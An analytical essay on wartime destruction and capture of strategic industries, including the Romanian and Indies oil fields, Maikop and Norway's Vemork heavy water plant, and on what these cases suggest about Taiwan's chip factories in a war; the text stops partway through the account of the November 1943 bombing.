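# Wartime destruction and capture of strategic industries, and what the cases imply for chip factories

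## What are industrial denial and capture, and why compare them with chip factories?

Industrial denial means making an industrial asset, such as an oil field, a refinery or a factory, useless to an enemy. A state can destroy the asset, disable it, move it away or cut off what it needs to run. Capture means taking control of the asset in order to use it, either on the spot or by carrying off its machines, documents or staff. Modern cases of both run from the Romanian oil fields in 1916 to the gas plants of the Persian Gulf in 2026. Taiwan, which China claims, has factories that make most of the world's advanced computer chips, and analysts now draw on these cases to argue about what would happen to those factories in a war.

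Scorched earth is a form of denial in which a retreating defender destroys assets on territory that is about to fall. An air force that bombs enemy refineries practises denial but not scorched earth, and so does a state that wrecks an ally's plant. Writers on Taiwan often blur this distinction. Kumar (2026), in *Why chips have become the world's most contested resource*, applies "scorched earth" to American bombing of Taiwanese factories. The distinction matters because scorched earth requires defenders to destroy their own livelihood rather than someone else's.

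"Denial" also has a separate meaning in strategy. Deterrence by denial discourages an attack by making it likely to fail, while deterrence by punishment discourages it by threatening harm to the attacker even if the attack succeeds. McKinney and Harris (2021) use the terms this way in *Broken Nest*, an article in the US Army War College's journal. They propose that Taiwan threaten to wreck its own chip plants, which is industrial denial used for deterrence by punishment.

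### Four routes to denial

The most obvious way to deny an enemy a plant is to destroy it. Neither the enemy nor the owner can then use it until it is rebuilt.

Removing the plant spares the owner some of that loss. Workers dismantle the machines and ship them to safety, as the Soviet Union did with many factories in 1941. This takes transport, a new site and enough warning, and output stops during the move.

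A state can also remove the workers and leave the plant standing. The enemy then holds the machines but lacks tacit knowledge, the know-how that workers gain from practice and documents do not fully convey. McKinney and Harris want the United States and its allies to plan with Taiwan to rapidly evacuate the staff who run its chip plants.

The remaining route is to cut off the plant's supply of spare parts, materials, energy and outside technicians. Several writers think this would be enough in Taiwan's case. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* argues that if China took over Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the island's dominant chipmaker, Washington could bar American firms from supporting its equipment, and the captured plants could not even maintain the machines they had. *Semiconductors are not a reason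 to defend Taiwan* (2024), from the Washington think tank Defense Priorities, reaches the same conclusion, and Tom's Hardware attributes a similar view to Taiwan's National Security Bureau.

McKinney answered them in *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence* (2024), arguing that Chinese engineers, given time, would probably find a "good enough solution", as they already had with an older generation of chip-printing machines. Both sides accept that a captured plant would struggle at first. They disagree about how long, and neither estimates the number of months.

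The routes can work together, and in all of them denial requires less than capture. A captor who wants to produce on site needs the plant, the people and the supplies at the same time, so a defender can prevent production by keeping any one of them unavailable for long enough.

### What a chip factory is and what it needs

A fab is a factory that makes semiconductor chips on silicon wafers, which are thin polished discs of very pure crystal. It builds the circuits layer by layer. A machine coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical called photoresist, and a lithography machine projects a pattern onto it. Other machines then etch material away along the pattern, lay down new films, or implant impurities that change how the silicon conducts. Inspection tools check for defects, and the cycle repeats. A wafer goes through hundreds of steps over weeks or months, all in clean rooms, because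 a speck of dust can ruin a circuit.

Chipmakers group their manufacturing processes into generations called nodes, labelled in nanometres; smaller numbers mean denser circuits. According to the OECD's *The chip landscape*, a fab needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography for nodes of 5 nanometres and below. Chipmakers use these nodes to make current smartphone processors and the chips that train AI systems. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes EUV machines.

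Fabs also need equipment other than lithography machines. The Council on Foreign Relations points to three American firms, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, whose tools deposit extremely thin layers of material or find defects a few nanometres across. Much of this equipment is long-lead, meaning that only a few suppliers make it, they build it to order, and delivery takes many months or years. The machines also need parts and visits from the makers' own technicians for as long as they run, so a fab keeps depending on the foreign firms that equipped it.

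Fabs also depend on supplies from several countries. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) traces raw materials to China and Ukraine, photoresists and specialty chemicals to Japan, and design software to the United States, South Korea and Europe. Fabs also need very pure gases, large volumes of purified water for rinsing wafers, and a steady supply of electricity. *U.S.-Taiwan Trade and Economic Relations* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) lists power and water shortages among Taiwan's economic problems. The island imports almost 98% of its energy, according to the same report, and fuel for its power stations arrives by sea.

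Knowledge is the hardest thing to list. Each step has a recipe of temperatures, times, gas flows and doses, and engineers tune the recipes against one another until most of the chips on a wafer work. The share that work is called the yield. Liao (2026), in *Chip competition is getting fierce*, calls TSMC's combination of process control, equipment coordination and high yields arguably the hardest manufacturing system in the world to replicate. This is a newspaper opinion piece and offers no measurement, but the Stimson Center, another Washington think tank, takes a similar view. It expects most advanced chips to keep coming from Taiwan despite TSMC's $165 billion investment in Arizona, because of the island's cluster of firms and pool of skilled workers.

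The Congressional Research Service put Taiwan's share of the world's advanced chips at about 90% in November 2026, but the figure depends on which chips count as advanced. The OECD includes every logic chip (the kind that computes, as opposed to memory) below 20 nanometres. Under that broader definition, Taiwan has a large lead but far less than a 90% share. In September 2025 it had capacity for 1.55 million wafers a month, compared with 0.84 million in the United States and 0.39 million in China.

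Even on the broad definition, the OECD's database has only 48 fabs able to make advanced logic. Of these, 96% make nothing else, whereas older kinds of fab often switch between products as demand shifts. If a leading-edge fab stopped, only a few other plants could replace its output, and they already have customers. An industry is a chokepoint when many other industries depend on it and it has few plants and no ready substitute, which is why people compare chipmaking to oil. Steve Blank, quoted by Defense Priorities, wrote in 2020 that controlling advanced chipmaking in this century may prove to be like controlling the oil supply in the last.

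### Who cites the wartime cases

Some people use history to judge a threat. Robert O'Brien, a former US national security adviser, told Semafor that the United States and its allies would never let China take control of Taiwan's fabs. He compared this to July 1940, when the Royal Navy attacked the French fleet at Mers-el-Kébir in Algeria to keep it from Germany, killing more than 1,000 sailors. Kumar writes that this attack, Operation Catapult, has become a reference point in policy discussions about chips. McKinney and Harris cite Sweden's wartime threat to its own iron mines. Fortune (2023) reported that their article was the War College's most-downloaded paper of the previous two years. In a later piece for 19FortyFive, the pair defended scorched earth as an old way to assure an invader that it would lose much and gain little.

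Others want to judge what a conqueror would gain. Pham and Scholten contrast fabs with the Indonesian oil fields that Japan seized in the Second World War. They argue that because oil is in the ground, whoever takes the territory takes the resource, whereas a fab is worth little without its foreign suppliers. If TSMC could make leading-edge chips from Taiwanese inputs alone, they add, the incentives would favour an invasion. The argument works well for fabs but less clearly for oil fields, because a wrecked field also needs drilling gear, skilled crews and tankers before it is worth anything to its captor. Capture also need not begin with an invasion, and the Baker Institute's *Silicon Hegemon* examines whether China could take over Taiwan's chip industry without one.

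None of these comparisons covers how much output a damaged industry loses or how long it takes to rebuild, though the arguments about threats and capture depend on both. McKinney quotes Michèle Flournoy, a former US under secretary of defense, who objected that destroying TSMC would cost the world economy two trillion dollars within the first year. How long such losses would continue depends on how long repairs take. The French fleet provides no evidence on this because warships are finished weapons. Sinking them removes a stock, while wrecking a factory interrupts production that may later resume. Evidence on recovery has to come from refineries, power stations, mines and factories.

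### Measuring lost output

Barrels of oil, tonnes of steel and silicon wafers have no common unit, so it helps to express each loss in months of the plant's own normal production. Suppose a plant normally makes Q units a month and an attack removes a share d of that output. The loss stays at that level for T0 months, and output then climbs back in a straight line over a further T months. During the outage the plant loses Q × d each month. During the climb the monthly loss shrinks steadily from Q × d to zero, so it averages half of Q × d. Adding the two parts gives

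lost output = Q × d × (T0 + T/2)

Suppose a plant that makes 100 units a month loses all its output, so that d = 1. It stands idle for three months and then recovers steadily over twelve. It loses 300 units while idle and another 600 during the recovery, for a total of 900 units, or nine months of normal output. Two-thirds of the loss comes after the plant has restarted, when it might already be reported as repaired.

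The same example shows why a recovery time means little without the share of output recovered. This plant is back to half its old output after nine months, 80% after between twelve and thirteen months, and all of it after fifteen. Someone could make the damage look light or heavy by choosing which figure to report.

Output seldom recovers in a straight line, so the formula gives only an estimate. The loss would have been 300 units if the plant had returned to full output as soon as the outage ended, and 1,500 if it had produced nothing until the last day of the fifteenth month. The formula's result is in the middle of that range. It also depends on what Q counts. The OECD measures a fab's capacity in wafer starts per month, the largest number of wafers it can process, regardless of what share of the chips work. A fab that restarted with poor yields could look fully recovered by that measure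 while shipping far fewer good chips than before.

A large loss of output does not prove that the denial achieved anything, because the enemy may have stocks to draw on. If an enemy that relied on the plant in the example had 900 units in a warehouse, it could use them over the fifteen months and never run short. With 300 units, it would begin to run short after three months. The length of the war also matters. If the fighting ended after six months, the plant would have lost only about 560 of the 900 units by then, and the remaining loss would come too late to help win the campaign. That later loss still serves McKinney's purpose, because he wants an invader to expect that it would never have working fabs.

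Recovery time also depends on who is rebuilding. An owner who gets a damaged plant back can call on the original suppliers and staff, while a captor may have neither. The same damage can therefore produce two quite different values of T, so an owner's quick rebuilding is weak evidence that an occupier would have rebuilt quickly.

The other difficulty is that the best-known cases are not representative. People remember an episode because the fires were enormous, the raid made a good story, or somebody published a survey of the ruins. A demolition order that nobody carried out leaves little trace, and neither does a plant that changed hands intact and resumed production. Successful threats leave even less evidence because there is no damage to record. People arguing about Taiwan then tend to pick the cases that suit them from this already skewed set.

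Relying on famous cases could bias the evidence in either direction, because very destructive attacks and very fast repairs both become famous. An average recovery time from a dozen such cases would therefore not mean much. The causes of a quick or slow repair are more useful: whether spare parts existed, whether the skilled workers stayed, and whether the attacks continued. An analyst can check those for any plant, including one that nobody has attacked yet.

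## Did wrecking oil fields keep the oil from the invader?

Oil fields offer about the closest thing to a repeated experiment in destroying an industry to keep it from an invader. Three times between 1916 and 1942, defenders wrecked an oil-producing region shortly before an invader captured it and sent in engineers to restart production. This happened in Romania in late 1916, in the Dutch East Indies (now Indonesia) in early 1942, and around Maikop, in the Soviet Caucasus, in August 1942. Germany was pumping about half of Romania's pre-war output by the second year of its occupation. Japan recovered most of the output of the Indies, but Germany got almost nothing from Maikop.

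The parts of an oil industry break in different ways. A well is a narrow hole lined with steel pipe, often hundreds of metres deep. To ruin it, crews drop stones and scrap iron down the hole or fill it with cement, and anyone who wants the oil must then clear the hole or drill again. (Burning wells, as in Kuwait in 1991, are a different problem.) Pipelines carry the crude to a refinery, where stills heat it and separate it into petrol, kerosene and fuel oil. Tanks hold the crude and the products. Burning the stored oil is the easiest part of the job and the only damage that nobody can repair, but it doesn't stop future production.

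### Romania, 1916

Romania entered the First World War on the Allied side in August 1916. On 31 October the British government discussed destroying Romania's oil, and on 4 November George Macdonogh, a general in military intelligence, gave the job to Lieutenant-Colonel John Norton-Griffiths, an engineer who specialised in tunnels and railways. According to Europe Centenary, a site on the history of the war, Macdonogh told him that he would go alone. Norton-Griffiths travelled through Scandinavia and Russia and reached Bucharest on 18 November. By late November enemy troops were close to the capital and to the oil district around Ploiești, north of the city.

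That left him less than three weeks, much of which he spent seeking permission. Two days after he arrived, the British envoy, Sir George Barclay, asked the Romanian government to authorise the destruction and promised that the Allies would compensate it. A Franco-Romanian commission oversaw the work but delayed it, hoping that the front would hold. Its Romanian members were willing to burn the stocks but wanted to spare the refineries, since their army might soon return. Norton-Griffiths recruited British engineers from the local oil companies and started without a clear order, at Târgoviște on 26 November and at Moreni two days later. Ploiești had 13 refineries and nearly half of the oil that he eventually burned, yet preparations there began only on 3 December. The fires started on 5 and 6 December. At Câmpina they started almost at the moment German troops entered the town.

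How far the Romanians had resisted became a legal question after the war. In the US State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Great Britain (Houghton)*, a note that Britain received in May 1927, Frank Kellogg argued that British officers had planned and carried out the destruction against Romanian opposition, and that the Romanians had used force to stop it in several instances. He was pressing a claim for Standard Oil, whose Romanian subsidiary had lost its plant. But Lord Robert Cecil had told the British parliament in October 1918 that the Romanian government had directed the destruction (Hansard, 1918). Each version suited the government that offered it, because whoever had ordered the destruction might have to pay for it. Kellogg's version is probably nearer the truth, because he drew on testimony from a British court case and the story of the stalling commission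 fits his account.

Most retellings give the damage as 1,500 wells and 70 refineries. The refinery figure looks too high, since the whole country had 62 refineries at the end of 1914, according to *The Centenary of Rumania's Oil Industry* (1959), an official history from communist Romania. *The report of the Minister of Finance to the Counsel of Ministers* put the loss at 26 refineries and 1,677 wells, of which 1,047 were producing. The Romanian Ministry of Finance was arguing for compensation, so it had no reason to play down the loss. The official history gives 1,045 productive wells for all of Romania in 1916, so Norton-Griffiths seems to have reached practically all of them.

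Estimates of the burned stocks vary more. Europe Centenary gives 830,000 tonnes, while the official history gives more than 230,000 tonnes at the refineries, plus the oil in field tanks. If the higher figure is right, the fires burned about half as much oil as Romania produced in 1915.

### How much oil Germany got from Romania

Accounts disagree on how far output fell, and some name no base year. GEO ExPro's *The Winning of Romanian Oil* puts the drop at three-quarters. A blog post, *The destruction of the Romanian oil wells in 1916* (2009), puts 1917 output at a third of the 1916 level. Two series of annual figures help resolve the disagreement. One is from the official history, and the other is from a German book of 1939, cited in Gliech's encyclopedia article *Petroleum* (2015).

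Romanian crude oil output, in millions of tonnes:

| Year | Foreign Languages Publishing House | Gliech |
|---|---|---|
| 1913 | 1.85 | 1.8 |
| 1914 | 1.81 | 1.8 |
| 1915 | no figure | 1.6 |
| 1916 | 0.90 | 0.9 |
| 1917 | no national total | 0.7 |
| 1918 | 0.97 | 0.1 |
| 1924 | 1.86 | no figure |

The series agree until 1916 and then diverge. Other figures suggest a total for 1917 of a little above 0.5 million tonnes. Europe Centenary puts German use of Romanian oil that year at 461,491 tonnes. The official history adds 57,389 tonnes from Moldavia, the north-eastern region that Romania still held, which brings the total to about 519,000 tonnes. A separate blog post, *romanian oil industry 1911 1916* (2012), gives 3,721,000 barrels, which is almost the same amount at a little over seven barrels to the tonne. Oil used is not quite the same as oil produced, so the match may be partly coincidence,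 but it still supports the estimate.

On that figure, output in 1917 was 28% of the 1913 level, close to the three-quarters drop that GEO ExPro reports. It was 32% of the 1915 level and 58% of the 1916 level, so the claim of "one-third" fits 1915 as the base year but not 1916. 1916 is a bad base year anyway because it includes the invasion and the demolition.

Gliech's 1918 figure of 0.1 million tonnes must be wrong, or must cover something other than the whole country, because the official history records 917,921 tonnes from the occupied territory alone that year. Output under German control had doubled in a year, to half the national total for 1913.

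Over 1917 and 1918, Romania lost the equivalent of about thirteen months of output at the 1915 rate. The demolition caused only part of this loss. Companies had been cutting their spending on drilling since 1914, and some fields were running down. At Câmpina, years of letting the oil gush uncontrolled had wasted the underground pressure, and output had fallen from 333,000 tonnes in 1910 to 57,600 in 1916.

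The refineries were working again before the wells. One of the largest, the Steaua Română plant at Câmpina, restarted in February 1917, two months after the fire. Wells took longer because most of the country's drillers still used percussion, pounding a heavy bit through the rock on steel rods, and a new well could take them one to two years. *Roumanian Oil Wells*, a newspaper report from November 1917, describes "hosts of workmen" clearing stones and metal out of holes up to 1,900 feet deep and drilling new wells where clearing was not worthwhile. According to the report, the fields were still desolate a year after the fires.

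Most Romanian oil workers had left with their army. They took rigs to Moldavia and more than doubled its small output between 1915 and 1917. But the Germans already knew the fields. German investors had held a third of the industry's capital in 1914, and Deutsche Bank had reorganised Steaua Română in 1903. That company's geologists and engineers stayed and helped the occupiers. Germany also planned to stay for a long time. A new German company received fifty-year concessions on state oil land, so it had reason to drill new wells as well as repair old ones.

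After the Germans left, output did not pass its 1913 level until 1924, but the slow recovery is poor evidence of how severe the damage was. GEO ExPro blames weak demand in post-war Europe, and the finance ministry complained that it lacked the money to restore the fields. The Germans, who were in a hurry, had raised output from about a quarter of the 1913 level to half in a single year, while the peacetime owners took six more years to restore the rest.

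### Who paid the owners

Barclay put the Allied promise to compensate Romania in writing on 3 December 1916, the day the preparations at Ploiești began. Hansard's *Rumanian oil wells compensation* (1922) records a British minister confirming this six years later. By then nobody had paid the oil companies. A commission had gone out in 1919 to inspect the damage on behalf of 49 claimants, and Hansard (1919) shows that Norton-Griffiths himself, the member of parliament for Wandsworth Central, led it.

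Britain held that it owed the companies nothing. It had made its promise to the Romanian government, and would honour it by cancelling part of Romania's war debt, as the two governments had agreed in 1921 (Hansard, 1923). Romania would not pay the companies unless the Allies provided the money. It gave way in November 1925, and a year later it signed a final agreement with the British companies (Hansard, *Rumanian oil properties*).

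In the official Romanian account, an international commission valued the damage at about £20 million, half of it the state's and half the companies'. The Allies eventually agreed to £4 million, which they set against Romania's war debts, while Romania had to pay the companies nearly £10 million. The account's writers had no wish to flatter Western governments, but the debates in parliament support their main point, that Romania sacrificed its industry at its allies' request, against its own judgement, and then bore most of the cost.

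### The Dutch East Indies, 1942

Japan produced only about a tenth of the oil it used. When the United States, Britain and the Dutch government in exile cut off Japan's oil imports in the summer of 1941, the fields of the Dutch East Indies became the main target of its drive south. Japanese troops had orders to take the oil centres quickly and undamaged, and Dutch troops were told to wreck them first.

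The Dutch wrecked the oil installations on Tarakan, an island off Borneo, and at Balikpapan, a refinery town on the Borneo coast, before both fell in January 1942. Together they accounted for 22.5% of the colony's oil, according to *Occupied by Japanese*, a set of news reports in New Zealand's *Greymouth Evening Star* of 17 February 1942. More than half came from southern Sumatra, where pipelines ran to two refineries on the river below Palembang. Royal Dutch Shell owned the one at Pladjoe, and the American company Standard-Vacuum owned the one across a tributary at Soengei Gerong.

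The destruction at Palembang was much less thorough than the newspaper and the Dutch communiqué claimed. De Vries found in *The Battle for Oil in the Dutch East Indies* that the oil companies had persuaded the army to plan only a limited demolition that would leave the main plant intact. The local commander also wanted to wait as long as he could. The newspaper called it the greatest deliberate demolition in history and reported that the Dutch had been preparing for two years, with fire, dynamite and cement. The communiqué said the army had set out "completely to destroy" the installations.

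On 14 February, Japanese paratroops arrived in aircraft with Allied markings. About a hundred of them landed at the refineries, and others attacked the airfield. Pladjoe fell almost without a fight, but British and Dutch troops fought their way back in that afternoon and killed about half of the attackers (Goralski and Freeburg, *Oil & War*, 1987). The raid failed to hold the refineries, but a larger Japanese force was on its way up the river. In the middle of the night, the commander received an order from Batavia, the colonial capital, to destroy everything after all.

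At Soengei Gerong, where a Dutch platoon had held off the paratroops, soldiers wrecked 80% of the refinery with delayed charges. At Pladjoe, the most important plant because it handled half of the colony's oil, they rushed the demolition and left. The refinery and its large storage tanks escaped serious damage, and the Japanese put out the fires and disarmed most of the remaining charges. The pipelines also survived.

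Both owners had lost property in Romania in 1916, and Standard Oil was still arguing about compensation in 1927. People at the companies probably remembered those losses in 1942, but whether this made them keener to protect their refineries is conjecture.

Japanese engineers restarted some oil installations at Tarakan, Balikpapan and Palembang within a few weeks, according to *The road to drain or gain* (van de Water, 2023), a doctoral thesis on Dutch business in Indonesia. De Vries writes that the Palembang refineries resumed production after six months. Both can be right, because a well can produce oil long before a refinery is fit to process it.

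According to Van de Water, oil output in 1942 was less than half of the 1938 level. It was 4 million tonnes in the twelve months from April 1942 and rose to 6.5 million tonnes in 1943, 90% of the 1938 level. It fell to 850,000 tonnes in 1945.

The US Strategic Bombing Survey's postwar report *Oil in Japan's War* gives a similar picture. By its figures, the southern fields produced 65.1 million barrels in 1940, 25.9 million in 1942, 49.6 million in 1943, 36.9 million in 1944 and 6.5 million in 1945. Output in 1943 was only 76% of the 1940 level. The choice of base year matters here, as it did in Romania, but on either measure Japan restored most of the output within two years. By the end of 1943 the fields had lost the equivalent of about ten months of production at the 1940 rate, not far from Romania's thirteen months, even though the Romanian demolition was much more thorough.

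Allied planners had expected this. Early in 1942 they passed on the Royal Dutch company's opinion that Japan could be producing oil at a rate of 2.9 million tonnes a year by the end of July, slightly more than the fields under discussion had produced before the occupation. The company added that this would be a considerable feat of engineering. A later Allied estimate of the oil Japan obtained in 1943 was 55 million barrels, only a little more than the fields actually produced.

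### Who repaired the Indies fields

Japan sent 4,000 oil technicians south, which Van de Water puts at 70% of all its skilled oil workers. It could spare them because it had so little oil at home for them to work on. On 8 May 1942, the American submarine *Grenadier* sank the liner *Taiyo Maru* off the coast of Japan. The ship was carrying about a thousand specialists to the occupied territories, many of them oil workers, and around 800 people died. The industry probably lost a lot of tacit knowledge in the sinking, which may have slowed the recovery, but output still almost doubled the following year.

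The Japanese also used workers who were already there. They temporarily released some Dutch and other Western engineers from internment, and at Palembang they forced about 150 oil employees to work for almost a year before sending them to prison camps. After that they relied on Indonesian workers. Van de Water stresses that the occupiers opened technical schools and promoted Indonesians to posts that the Dutch had kept from them. De Vries, drawing on the oil company's annual reports, writes that the remaining staff could hardly maintain the machinery, and that this and a lack of investment badly reduced output. The company had an interest in believing that nobody else could run its refinery. Production peaked in 1943, after most of the experienced staff had gone, and some of the later decline may well have been due to neglect.

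### The oil that never reached Japan

Restoring the fields was not enough for Japan, because the oil still had to be shipped thousands of kilometres home. About 40% of the first year's output went to Japan. According to the Bombing Survey, the share fell to 29% in 1943 and 13.5% in 1944, and no oil got through in 1945. These shares amounted to roughly 10 million barrels in 1942, 14 million in 1943 and 5 million in 1944. Japanese warships and garrisons in the south burned a good deal of the rest, but the factories, training squadrons and ships in home waters depended on tankers, which Allied submarines and aircraft were sinking.

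The fields produced about 11 million barrels more in 1944 than in 1942, yet Japan received only half as much oil. The demolitions cut production for about a year and then lost most of their effect, while the attacks on shipping did more harm each year. The Allies also bombed the Palembang refineries, but American bombers achieved little there in August 1944. When more accurate British strikes followed in January 1945, few tankers were left to collect the oil.

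Japan's planners had half expected this. Goralski and Freeburg recount that early in 1941 a study for the War Ministry predicted severe shipping losses and acute fuel shortages by the third year of a war with the United States and Britain, if it began that spring. Until then Japan could draw on its stocks, which stood at 70 million barrels at the start of 1941, enough for 16 to 24 months, so the six months of repairs at Palembang mattered little. Even if the Dutch had wrecked Pladjoe as thoroughly as Soengei Gerong, Japan could probably have waited for repairs.

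### Maikop, 1942

In the Second World War, Germany's main source of crude was again Romania, now an ally. American bombers attacked Romania's refineries in 1943 and 1944, but even before those raids Romanian oil was not enough, and in the summer of 1942 Hitler sent an army group to take the much larger oil fields of the Soviet Caucasus. Germany had trained special units to seize oil sites early and intact. James Foggo, a retired American admiral who wrote the foreword to the 2021 edition of Goralski and Freeburg, notes that this method had worked much better in Poland than in the Caucasus.

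German tanks reached the town of Maikop on 9 August 1942. The wells lay in wooded foothills to the south-west and had produced roughly two million tonnes a year before the war. Soviet crews had plugged them with cement and scrap, burned the stocks, and sent away much of the movable equipment. Most of the skilled workers were gone. Daniel Yergin writes in *The Prize*, his history of the oil industry, that the demolition extended even to the small workshops. This mattered because a repair crew far from home depends on local workshops for every bolt and fitting it did not bring.

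Germany gave the job of restoring the field to the Technical Brigade for Mineral Oil, a military unit of several thousand men set up for such work. The brigade had drillers and engineers but few heavy drilling rigs. Germany's own oil industry was short of rigs, and any it could spare had to cross Ukraine on railways already overloaded with ammunition and food for the front. Partisans in the hills attacked the working parties. The front had stopped in the mountains a short distance beyond the wells, so the brigade was working almost in the battle zone.

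By January 1943, according to Yergin, the Germans were getting no more than 70 barrels a day from Maikop, which is about ten tonnes, or roughly 0.2 per cent of the old rate. By then the Soviet victory at Stalingrad was threatening to cut off the German forces in the Caucasus, and they withdrew. The Red Army was back in Maikop by the end of the month.

### Why Japan succeeded where Germany failed

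The simplest explanation is how long the invader held the fields. Japan held the Indies for three and a half years, and Germany held Maikop for less than six months. Six months after the invader arrived, the demolitions at Palembang and in Romania would have looked very successful. The Palembang refineries were only just coming back into production by then, and by one account the Germans got no oil at all in Romania until the spring of 1917.

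Time cannot be the whole explanation, though. Some installations in the Indies were running within weeks and a large Romanian refinery within two months, but five months of work at Maikop had produced very little oil. With another year, the brigade might have reached roughly the output Germany had in Romania in 1917, but nothing in its first five months suggests that it was on course to do so.

What the defenders left behind seems to have mattered at least as much. At Palembang, the Japanese found the pipelines intact and the colony's most important refinery nearly so. In Romania, thorough demolition of the wells did not stop the Germans, who could still work with the ruins. At Maikop, where the wells were also thoroughly demolished, the rigs, spare parts and workshops had gone too, and the Germans were stopped because their brigade could not bring in replacements.

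Skilled crews were necessary in every case, but their numbers do not explain the difference. The Germans sent thousands of men to Maikop, as the Japanese did to the Indies. Local knowledge may explain more. In Romania the Germans had help from Steaua Română's own geologists, and in the Indies the Japanese had help from captured Dutch engineers for most of the first year. At Maikop, the people who knew where the pipe was weak and which wells were worth clearing had left.

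The Japanese at Palembang also had security that the crews at Maikop never had. Nobody seriously attacked the Palembang refineries between the spring of 1942 and the summer of 1944, so the Japanese could repair equipment once and then use it. It is hard to say how much oil Germany lost to the partisans at Maikop, since a field without rigs would have produced little even without attacks, but guarding the work took men, and fear slowed it.

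Three cases are too few to separate five causes reliably, especially since all five worked against Germany at Maikop. Comparisons within a case are a better guide. In Romania, the same engineers with the same supplies had a refinery running long before they had cleared the wells, which suggests that plugged wells were harder to repair than refineries in 1916. By 1942, drillers in the Indies had faster rotary rigs, which cut the time to drill a new well from a year or two to a few months. The same demolition would therefore have delayed an invader less in 1942 than in 1916, provided that the invader had the rigs.

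Invaders needed transport both to bring in equipment and to take out oil. Germany could not get equipment into Maikop. Japan repaired the wells in the Indies and produced more oil there in 1944 than in its first year, but it could not get the oil out, and its home islands ran out of fuel. Germany had neither problem in Romania, which lay next to the Central Powers and had railways and the Danube. This probably helped Germany as much as anything its engineers did.

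## What did the attacks on Norway's heavy water plant achieve?

During the Second World War, Germany got almost all its heavy water from one factory, whereas an oil region has hundreds of wells. The factory was at Vemork, near Rjukan in southern Norway, and German physicists wanted the heavy water for a nuclear reactor. The Allies tried three times to destroy the factory between November 1942 and November 1943, and in February 1944 Norwegian saboteurs sank a ferry carrying heavy water made there. Germany ended the war without a working reactor, possibly because of these attacks. They probably did not prevent a German atomic bomb, because Germany had given up any serious attempt to build one before the first attack.

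### Why Germany depended on Vemork

Heavy water is water in which the hydrogen is deuterium, a form with an extra neutron. Only about one in 7,000 hydrogen atoms in nature is deuterium. An electric current splits water into hydrogen and oxygen, and because ordinary hydrogen comes off more readily, the remaining water slowly becomes richer in deuterium. According to *An Early History of Heavy Water* (Waltham, 1998), producing one litre at 10% concentration takes 2,700 litres of ordinary water and 320 megawatt-hours of electricity.

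Only a company already splitting huge amounts of water could make heavy water cheaply. Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian fertiliser maker, split water to get hydrogen for ammonia and had its own hydroelectric station at Vemork. Jomar Brun, who ran its hydrogen research, and the scientist Leif Tronstad saw that the company could sell heavy water as a sideline. By January 1935 it was selling heavy water more than 99% pure at a tenth of the American price. The customers were laboratories that wanted a few grams or litres, so nobody had much reason to build a rival plant.

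Nuclear fission, discovered in Berlin in late 1938, changed that. When a neutron splits an atom of uranium-235, the atom releases more neutrons, which can split other atoms in a chain reaction. But uranium-235 makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium, and the rest tends to absorb fast neutrons. A reactor that runs on natural uranium therefore needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing them. Heavy water is the best moderator. A running reactor also turns some of its uranium into plutonium, which can fuel a bomb.

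Very pure graphite can replace heavy water in a reactor, and the Americans used it in the first one in December 1942. The Germans had dropped graphite in January 1941, after the physicist Walther Bothe measured how far neutrons travelled through a graphite sphere before capture. He got about 35 centimetres, but the correct figure is about 50. Reed (2020), in *Piles of piles*, treats this as an experimental error that left the programme dependent on Norway. *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (2024) disputes the story of "Bothe's mistake", which Werner Heisenberg, the programme's leading theorist, helped to spread after the war. According to this paper, the Americans could make graphite from very pure petroleum coke, and Bothe was right that German graphite was impractical. Waltham adds that the Germans suspected impurities and worked out how to refine the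 graphite further, but Army Ordnance, which was paying, refused to run the trials because of their cost.

At the end of 1941 two German chemists, Paul Harteck and Klaus Clusius, proposed building a heavy water plant in Germany, but Army Ordnance chose to expand Vemork because that was cheaper. Germany therefore depended on a single factory in an occupied country partly by its own choice.

German physicists estimated that one reactor would need four to five tons of heavy water. They started with none, because in March 1940, a month before Germany invaded Norway, a French intelligence officer named Allier had persuaded Norsk Hydro to hand over its whole stock of 185 kilograms. The Germans captured the plant intact and raised its output from about 20 litres a year to about a ton. Norsk Hydro's own history, *The heroes of Telemark*, puts output at 100 kilograms a month at the start of 1942. At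 that rate, producing enough for one reactor would take about four years, so the Germans ordered new equipment meant to do it in one.

A reactor does not use up its heavy water, so Germany needed a fixed total rather than a steady supply. Each loss pushed back the date when it would have enough.

### The gliders and the commandos

The British first planned to land engineers by glider. In October 1942 four Norwegians parachuted onto the Hardanger Plateau, the high moorland above Rjukan, to prepare a landing site. *The Vemork Action* (Helberg, 1947), written by one of the four, describes waiting with lights on the night of 19 November, hearing aircraft overhead and seeing nothing land. Two bombers had set out from Scotland, each towing a glider. Both gliders and one of the bombers crashed, and 41 men died, including the crash survivors, whom the Germans captured and killed.

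The operation did no damage to Vemork, and it made the next attempt harder. The Germans found maps in one of the gliders that showed the plant was the target. They searched every house in Rjukan and arrested many people. At the plant, they doubled the sentries, laid mines and installed floodlights.

The second team, six Norwegians, parachuted in during February 1943 and joined the four men on the plateau. Nine of the ten made the attack on the night of 27–28 February. A guarded bridge led to the plant across a deep gorge, but Helberg had found a passable route down to the frozen river and up the other side, which the Germans believed nobody would try. One party covered the guardhouse while another looked for a way into the basement, where the heavy water cells were. Two men crawled in through a cable tunnel, and a third broke a window. They had practised on wooden models in England and cut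 their charges to size in advance.

The explosion wrecked the cells, and Germany lost 500 kilograms of heavy water. The rest of the factory was unharmed apart from broken windows. A guard came to the door, shone a torch at the building and went back to bed. Nobody was hurt, and the Germans took no reprisals. According to National Geographic (2016), the German commander in Norway called the raid "a brilliant coup".

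The plant was working again within three months according to *Hitler's Sunken Secret* (2005), a PBS television documentary, and within six according to Hydro's history. Both may be right, because water must pass through many stages to become pure, so the cells can run for some time before they produce anything useful. At 100 kilograms a month, the lost stock equalled five months of production. Together with the stoppage, this loss set Germany back by roughly eight to eleven months. At the lower figure, at least half of the delay came from the lost stock rather than the damaged machinery.

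### The bombing of November 1943

Leslie Groves, the American general in charge of the atomic bomb project, was unhappy that the Germans had repaired the plant so quickly and wanted a mass air raid. The Allies had considered bombing it in 1942, but Tronstad, by then in London planning sabotage, had argued against it. He warned that bombs would kill many civilians and would probably miss a basement under a huge building of steel and stone.

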